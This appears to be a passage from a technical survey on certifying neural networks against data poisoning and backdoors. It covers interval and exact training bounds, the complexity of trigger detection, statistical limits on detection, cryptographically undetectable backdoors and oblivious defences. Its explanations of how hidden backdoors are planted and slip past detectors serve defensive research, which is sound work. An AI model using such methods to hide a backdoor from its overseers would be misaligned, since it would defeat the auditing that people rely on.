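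One of its theorems applies to partitioning. Pick one of $N$ networks at random. If $R$ changes to the training set affect at most $R$ of them, the chance of picking an affected one is at most $R/N$, and otherwise only the trigger matters. If the trigger alone can shift the vote by $\tau_b$, the total is

$$\tau = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)\tau_b$$

With 100 networks, ten changes and a trigger as large as the noise, $\tau$ is 44.5%, compared with 38.3% for the trigger alone. The same framework covers DP-SGD, a common private training method that limits each example's gradient and adds noise to every update. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the framework produced better poisoning guarantees for DP-SGD than earlier privacy-based calculations.

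### Bounds carried through training

A checker can also follow the training run and bound every weight that a tampered dataset could produce, without voting or adding noise. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends a method from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) that keeps an interval for each weight. Before each update, the method bounds the gradient of every example in the batch, uses the worst case for the examples the attacker may have changed, and widens the intervals accordingly.

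For example, take one weight with the value 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of four examples whose gradients are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Training clips every gradient to lie between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of any replaced example. Without tampering, the average gradient is 0.5. An attacker who can replace one example can raise the average to at most 0.7, by replacing 0.2 with 1, or lower it to at least 0.025, by replacing 0.9 with −1. After the update, the weight lies between 0.93 and 0.9975. The gradients in the next step depend on this uncertain weight, so they are intervals too, and the bounds widen again.

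A verifier then checks that all networks within the final intervals give the input the same label. To cover backdoors, it must also allow for every permitted trigger on that input. *FullCert* (2024) likewise gives a deterministic guarantee that covers both training and test inputs. None of these guarantees involves sampling error, but they assume a fixed order of the examples and fixed initial weights, so a certificate applies to one random seed.

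The intervals contain many networks that no attack could produce. The method picks the worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them, and it lets the attacker use the full budget again in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness on a classifier with ten weights and 128 training examples, where the attacker could flip one label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 339.7. Treating the whole training run as a single optimisation problem reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

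Simple intervals work better with large batches, few passes through the data and small changes to the training data. For a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts household electricity use, they gave meaningful error bounds even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. The intervals are much weaker for classifiers with many labels, so for MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues compressed each image to 32 numbers and considered only attacks on the labels.

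*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) presented the first check of training that is both sound and complete. The method expresses the attacker's choices, each gradient update and the final test as one system of equations and inequalities, and a solver searches for the most damaging dataset. If the solver finishes, it returns either a working attack or a proof that none exists.

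So far this is practical only for tiny problems. The experiments used linear models and at most 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With six or more flips, it still gave a valid bound. Interval-style methods certified 0% of test inputs in all of these experiments, partly because one altered example has a large effect on such small datasets.

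Separate certificates exist for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as documents. Rose and Oprea cite work by Sabanayagam and colleagues and by Gosch and colleagues that covers poisoned data, backdoors and changed labels. These certificates replace training with a formula called the neural tangent kernel, which describes training exactly only for infinitely wide networks. Sosnin and colleagues caution that the guarantees may be incomplete for networks of ordinary size.

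### Backdoors as features of the data

The guarantees above don't depend on finding the poisoned examples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues explain why these are hard to find even with full access to the training set. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to another picture made the network more likely to classify it as a cat. A picture of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labelled, so nothing in the data marks it as an attack.

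Their argument is that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. They propose an assumption tied to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image. Let $g(k)$ be the average performance on images with the feature when exactly $k$ training images have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

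$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A planted trigger should have high strength, because it has no effect on the network's output when $k$ is zero and determines the output once $k$ is large. If a natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to remove the planted trigger rather than that feature.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear model to predict a network's result on each image based on which other images it was trained on. Training on one poisoned image strongly pushes a network toward the labels of the other poisoned images. If the trigger is sufficiently stronger than all other features of the same frequency and the linear model is accurate enough, the group whose members have the greatest such effect on one another is provably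 the poisoned one. Finding that group exactly is too slow, so they used a local search, removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, and retrained.

Before the repair, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 10.67% to 75.58% across eight attacks. Afterward it ranged from 83.13% to 85.06%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better in six of the eight attacks, but in another it left accuracy on images with the trigger at 71.27%. Removing 10% of the data also discards many clean images. When the attacker had poisoned 1.5% of the data, at least 85% of the removed images were clean.

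The assumption failed in one experiment because the attack was too large. With 5% of the images poisoned, even half of the dataset contained so many triggers that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data solved the problem, but a defender who does not know the size of the attack cannot easily tell which sample size to use.

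Partition-and-vote methods avoid the question of which features are natural, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that these methods also make an assumption: they rely on features that appear in more training examples than the attacker can change. Many useful features in real datasets are rarer than that. Part of this limitation is unavoidable for any method that satisfies the property. If only nine training images show a rare road sign, and a certificate for a picture of that sign covers nine deletions, the network must give the same label after all nine are deleted, so it cannot have learned that label from them.

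## Limits on checking: computational hardness and hidden backdoors

On some networks, the checking methods described so far run out of time, return "unknown" or have a small chance of error. Better engineering can make these failures rarer but cannot eliminate them all. Complexity theory limits how quickly any program can decide a property of the hardest networks. Even with unlimited computing time, a detector can learn only a limited amount about tampering from training data, for statistical reasons. A dishonest trainer can also use cryptography to hide certain backdoors from every program that finishes in a reasonable time.

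### A network as a logical formula

Wurm starts from the observation that a piecewise linear network is itself a logical formula. A ReLU neuron with input $z$ and output $y$ satisfies

$$(z \ge 0 \wedge y = z)\ \vee\ (z < 0 \wedge y = 0)$$

and $z$ is a sum of earlier values multiplied by fixed weights. Joining these conditions with "and" gives a formula for the whole network, with a length proportional to the network's size. The formula needs only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, a language that logicians call real addition.

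To state a property of the network, we put quantifiers over inputs in front of this formula. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty of deciding such a sentence depends on how often its quantifiers alternate between "there is" and "for every". With only "there is", the problem is in NP, meaning that every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For example, "some perturbed input changes the label" is proved by giving such an input. Local robustness is the negation of that sentence, so it is in co-NP, where every "no" answer has a short proof. "There is a trigger such that every input gets the target label" belongs to a class one level higher, $\Sigma_2^P$. Confirming that a guessed trigger works is itself a co-NP problem.

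A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most complexity theorists believe that no program can solve a complete problem for any of these classes in polynomial time. The table gives part of Wurm's classification for ReLU networks.

| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Do all perturbed inputs keep their label? | for every input | co-NP-complete |
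| Does the output ignore a secret part of the input? | for every pair of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when one input rises? | for every pair of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does some trigger with finitely many pixel values work on every input in a region? | there is a trigger, for every input | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| The same, with real pixel values | there is a trigger, for every input | in $\Sigma_2^P$, hardness open |
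| Does every input have a small perturbation that changes its label? | for every input, there is a perturbation | in $\Pi_2^P$, the mirror image of $\Sigma_2^P$; hardness open |
| Can small errors in the weights cause a violation? | there are weights, there is an input | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |

The problem in the last row falls outside the hierarchy because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values, and formulas of real addition don't allow such products. It is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the class of questions about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even if the network has no nonlinear functions and each weight can be off by only a tiny amount. A verifier that treats weights as constants therefore cannot cover memory faults just by turning the weights into variables.

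Wurm also concludes that certifying that a network is robust at no input is harder than certifying robustness at one input. This conclusion does not yet follow, because the proof gives only an upper bound on the complexity of the first problem.

Robustness verification has been known to be computationally hard since the Reluplex paper of 2017. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains, a complete verifier must fall back on a search that takes exponential time in the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is still NP-hard for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer, even if the verifier may ignore violations smaller than a fixed numerical tolerance.

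### Why trigger detection is one level higher

Let $I$ be the set of pixels under a patch, $G$ the finite set of values they may take, and $A$ a region of inputs. With $x[I\mapsto\tau]$ for the input $x$ after the patch $\tau$ has replaced those pixels, Wurm's trigger problem is to decide whether

$$\exists\tau\in G^I\ \forall x\in A:\ f(x[I\mapsto\tau]) = t$$

Wurm proves this problem hard by translating a known $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem into it. The known problem is to decide, for a logical formula made of clauses with variables in two groups, $u$ and $v$, whether some choice of the $u$ variables leaves no choice of the $v$ variables that satisfies the formula.

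In the translation, every variable becomes a pixel, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The network computes a score $M$, which is the number of satisfied clauses. If there are $m$ clauses, the target label has the constant score $m-\frac12$, so the network outputs that label exactly when at least one clause fails. The patch covers the $u$ pixels, so a trigger works on every input if and only if the values it sets for $u$ make the formula unsatisfiable for the remaining variables.

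The formula $(u \vee v) \wedge (u \vee \neg v)$ has two clauses, so the target label's score is 1.5. Painting the $u$ pixel black makes $u$ false, which reduces the clauses to $v$ and $\neg v$. At most one of these can hold, so $M$ is at most 1 and the target label always wins, which makes black a trigger. Painting the pixel white makes both clauses true, so $M$ is 2 and the target label loses.

Grey values of $v$ are not a problem, because Wurm's network never gives a grey pixel a higher clause count than it would get after rounding to black or white. Grey values in the patch can be a problem, because a pixel at exactly one half makes both $u$ and "not $u$" count as false. A trigger could then falsify a clause such as "$u$ or not $u$", which is true whether $u$ is true or false. This is why the one-pixel network described earlier has a grey trigger but no black or white one.

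The reduction also works for more than two pixel values. For 256 grey levels, one can add a steep ramp that outputs the truth value 0 up to level 127 and 1 from level 128. No such ramp exists for all real values, because a ReLU network is continuous and must therefore map some inputs to values between 0 and 1. It is still open whether the real-valued problem is as hard.

Wurm infers that a scanner cannot solve the trigger problem with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt. A scanner that runs the verifier on each candidate trigger therefore can't limit itself to polynomially many candidates and always be correct.

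This conclusion holds only if patches can grow with the network. A 3-by-3 patch with 256 grey levels can be filled in a huge but constant number of ways, so for this patch size the problem is formally in co-NP, although no computer could run that many checks.

### A finite test set lowers the class

Pham and Sun measure a success rate on listed images, whereas the problem in the theorem requires success on a whole region. Wurm therefore goes too far in describing their procedure as a check for essentially the same problem and in presenting the theorem as a lower bound on its difficulty. For $K$ listed images, the formula given earlier for a violation contains "there is a trigger" and a count, but no "for every input". Anyone who proposes a trigger can prove that it works by stamping it on the $K$ images, running the network $K$ times and counting the successes. This takes polynomial time,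 so the existence of a trigger is in NP, and backdoor-freeness on a listed dataset is in co-NP, like local robustness.

The same holds if patch pixels can take any real value. The proof then consists of a list of the images on which the trigger works and the neurons active for each one. Given this list, the conditions on the patch are linear inequalities, which a program can solve quickly.

The problem is also NP-hard. The proof uses the clause-counting network, a single image and a patch that covers every pixel, with the target label winning when $M$ exceeds $m-\frac12$. A trigger then exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. Grey pixels don't change this, because they never satisfy more clauses than their rounded versions.

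Listing the images therefore removes a level of difficulty, so a single VNN-LIB query with $K$ copies of the network can express the property. Solving that query can still take exponential time.

If the success rate is defined over a distribution with too many images to list, such as all the outputs of an image generator, an exact checker has to count successes for each candidate trigger. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) analyses a problem of this form, in which logical rules process a network's output probabilities. Finding exact bounds on the result is $NP^{\#P}$-hard, because it combines a search with a count at every step.

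### Exact counting and estimation

Probabilistic robustness depends on how many perturbed inputs fail, not just whether one does. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete. The Reluplex proof turns a logical formula into a network, and the paper shows that each assignment satisfying the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A program that counts violations could therefore also count satisfying assignments, which is the standard #P-complete problem.

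Their exact algorithm uses branch and bound, halving every region where an ordinary verifier finds both a violating and a satisfying input. For a tiny two-input network, it counts 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, a rate of 87.7%.

The number of regions soon becomes too large for exact counting, so Marzari and colleagues also offer an approximation. It keeps a random half after every cut until exact counting becomes feasible, then doubles the count once for each cut. The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in a single run, so they divide it by a safety factor $2^\beta$ and take the lowest value from $t$ runs. By Markov's inequality, this value exceeds the true violation rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$, or about 0.1% for ten runs with $\beta=1$. Because the method gives only a lower bound on the violation rate, it can refute a claim of probabilistic robustness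 but not prove one.

This hardness applies to exact answers. A single image can determine whether at least 99% of the $2^{784}$ black-and-white images keep their label. But a tester who accepts a margin around 99% and a small chance of error needs only a few thousand random samples, whatever the size of the network. So probabilistic robustness is much easier than local robustness to decide approximately, even though it is harder to decide exactly.

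### How often the worst case occurs

Completeness results concern the hardest instances, and Wurm acknowledges that a $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem may have many easy ones. In the robustness experiments of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a leading complete verifier with a limit of 45 seconds per query timed out on 1% of instances for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% for traffic signs and 5% for TaxiNet, a network for aircraft taxiing. Most queries at that scale are evidently far from the worst case.

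Two findings limit this reassurance. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge for verifiers. Wurm also cites a 2026 proof by Mojtaba Soltanalian that, even with small random noise added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. Hard instances are therefore not limited to a few networks that a slight change to the weights would make easy to verify.

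Averages over honestly trained networks are also a poor guide when an attacker supplies the network, since the attacker can choose a hard one.

### What data can reveal about tampering

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study a limit that does not depend on computing time. In their definition, an attacker interferes with probability one half. If the attacker does not interfere, all $N$ training examples come from a clean distribution $P_0$. If the attacker does, each example comes from a second distribution $P_b$, chosen by the attacker, with probability $\gamma$, and from $P_0$ otherwise. A detector's risk is the probability that it misjudges whether the attacker interfered. Random guessing has a risk of one half, and an $\alpha$-error detector has a risk of at most $\alpha$ for every permitted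 pair of distributions.

They compare four types of detector, each with more information than the one before:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | the trained network and some extra clean examples |
| 1 | the full training set and some extra clean examples |
| 2 | the full training set and the exact clean distribution |
| 3 | the full training set, the clean distribution and the attacker's distribution |

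Anything impossible for Type 2 is also impossible for Types 0 and 1. To avoid trivial failures, the definition excludes attacks that barely change the data. It requires the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$, which is 1 when the two never overlap, to be at least $1-\beta$ for some small $\beta$.

A Type 3 detector's task is then easy. If the distributions never overlap, it raises an alarm whenever it finds an example that only the attacker could have produced. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, a training set of 1,000 contains no such example with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

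Pichler and colleagues prove that if the alphabet $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all possible training examples, is infinite and some overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions is allowed, no Type 2 detector can guarantee a lower risk than guessing. In the proof, clean examples are drawn uniformly at random from a huge set. The attacker picks a random subset containing a small share $\beta$ of those items and draws all poisoned examples from it. The two distributions hardly overlap, but a detector without access to this subset receives what look like random items in both cases. Only repeated items can distinguish the cases, and repeats become arbitrarily rare as the subset grows.

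For a finite alphabet, an $\alpha$-error detector of Type 2 needs at least this many training examples:

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

The Iris dataset of flower measurements has an alphabet of about 2.24 million possible examples. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is

$$N \ \ge\ -0.80 + \sqrt{0.65 + 2238\times1.609}\ \approx\ 59.2$$

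or 60 examples. Iris has 150, so the theorem does not rule out detection. It does not establish that detection is possible either. A second theorem guarantees a detector only above about $4\times10^{13}$ examples, even if the attacker poisons the entire training set. For MNIST, the lower bound is about $10^{942}$ examples, which no dataset could reach.

The theorem concerns whether someone altered the training data, not how the network behaves. The definition does not require the attacker's examples to create a working trigger, and the random list in the proof might not create one. Backdoor-freeness depends only on the finished network, so a complete verifier could in principle decide it without any information about the data. The proof also relies on clean data that look like random noise, and real photographs do not look like that.

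A second example by Pichler and colleagues does involve harmful poisoning. A detector tests whether the data's distribution along one fixed direction looks normal. An attacker who knows the direction moves examples and flips their labels without changing the distribution along it. Poisoning about half of 150 examples changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the test returned a p-value of 0.24 and did not flag the data.

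Like Khaddaj and colleagues, they conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the attacker or the data, but they also prove that suitable assumptions are enough. If a program can learn from clean examples to recognise unusual data for the permitted distributions, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples performs arbitrarily close to a Type 3 detector. This fits the mixed record of practical detectors, which often find the attacks their designers had in mind and miss others.

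### Backdoors that no efficient program can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no polynomial-time program can detect without a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can change the label of any input by changing the input slightly. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

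One result covers every classifier but assumes that the user can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Such a user cannot feasibly find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

The other result holds even if the user can read all the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of classifier. For random Fourier features, it depends on certain lattice problems being hard, and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it depends on the hardness of finding a hidden clique in a random graph.

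These results limit what fast robustness verifiers can certify. Suppose an honest training method always produces robust networks, and a trainer can produce backdoored networks that no efficient program can distinguish from the honest ones. Suppose also that every input to a backdoored network has an adversarial example. A sound verifier then never certifies a backdoored network. If it were also fast and certified a noticeable share of the honest networks, it could be used to distinguish the two kinds, contradicting the first assumption. A fast, sound verifier must therefore answer "unknown" for almost all the honest networks. This argument does not apply to verifiers that are allowed exponential time.

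Wurm notes that neither this result nor the $\Sigma_2^P$ classification implies the other. The classification needs no cryptographic assumption but concerns the worst case, while the cryptographic result concerns networks that an attacker can produce.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, extended the query-only result to image classifiers and used the same idea to watermark networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved that backdoors can be hidden in pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, including vision transformers, from users who can read every weight. Their proof assumes that no efficient program can solve Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data.

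This result matters for backdoor-freeness because the trigger is one fixed, small change added to every image, whereas in the 2022 results the change can depend on the input. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on more than 93% of images for each of three architectures. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing.

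Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The theorem compares backdoored networks with clean ones that should classify exactly like the original, so an ordinary accuracy test would detect a drop of 8.5 points. The theorem's conditions therefore seem to hold only loosely in some cases at these network sizes.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for certain networks, a detector cannot reliably tell honest and backdoored versions apart even with unlimited computing time, because their weights have almost the same probability distribution. The theorem requires whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

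This backdoor instead lets the trainer find pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, which nobody else can feasibly do under standard cryptographic assumptions. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks, so a specification that forbids them would be false for both versions. The only difference is that the dishonest trainer can find them, which no formula about the network's behaviour can express.

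Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 paper for not comparing the key holder with an attacker who lacks the key. In one of the paper's constructions, such an attacker can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the undetectable backdoor adds little danger.

### Attackers who can only poison data

Cryptographic results assume that the trainer controls more than the training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that an attacker who can only poison labels is weaker. Kaneko treats a backdoor as a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Training turns labelled examples of that rule into a network that follows it, so the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well. Poisoning therefore cannot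 install a rule that is too hard for any efficient program to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance level when it was not.

The defender needs examples that are correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. An auditor who does not know whether a backdoor exists has no such examples, so the result covers reconstructing a known backdoor but not detecting an unknown one. The result also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly.

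### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To compute $30+50$, the user picks a random number, say 73, and runs the program on $30+73$, which is 3, and $50-73$, which is 77. The user then runs it again to add the two results, which gives 80. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, without finding out which questions the program gets wrong.

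For a classifier or another predictive model, a wrapper replaces the input of interest with random inputs that each look typical. The model must answer most of these correctly, because otherwise its overall accuracy would be visibly poor. The wrapper is secure if its final answer is essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. The proofs assume nothing about the model and do not require access to its weights. They rely instead on assumptions about the true labels:

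- If the labels are close to a function with a few dominant Fourier components, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the method produces an entire clean model.
- If the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, a cheaper method produces a clean answer for one input at a time.

Nobody has shown that photograph labels meet either condition. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Any such guarantee applies only to the wrapper, so the supplied network may still violate backdoor-freeness.

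Randomized smoothing can also be applied to a network without inspecting it, but it queries only points near the input. An attacker who targets one input can corrupt the network's outputs at all of those points without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. The 2022 paper had already found that adding noise neutralises a backdoor only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare larger changes.

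Retraining does not reliably remove backdoors either. The 2022 paper proves that its query-only backdoors can survive further gradient descent, and Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in only some configurations.

A buyer could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran an agreed training program correctly. The proof would have to cover the program's random numbers as well as its data, and producing it takes considerably more computation than training. This approach also requires the buyer to be able to specify the training program, so it doesn't help a buyer who is paying for the supplier's expertise.
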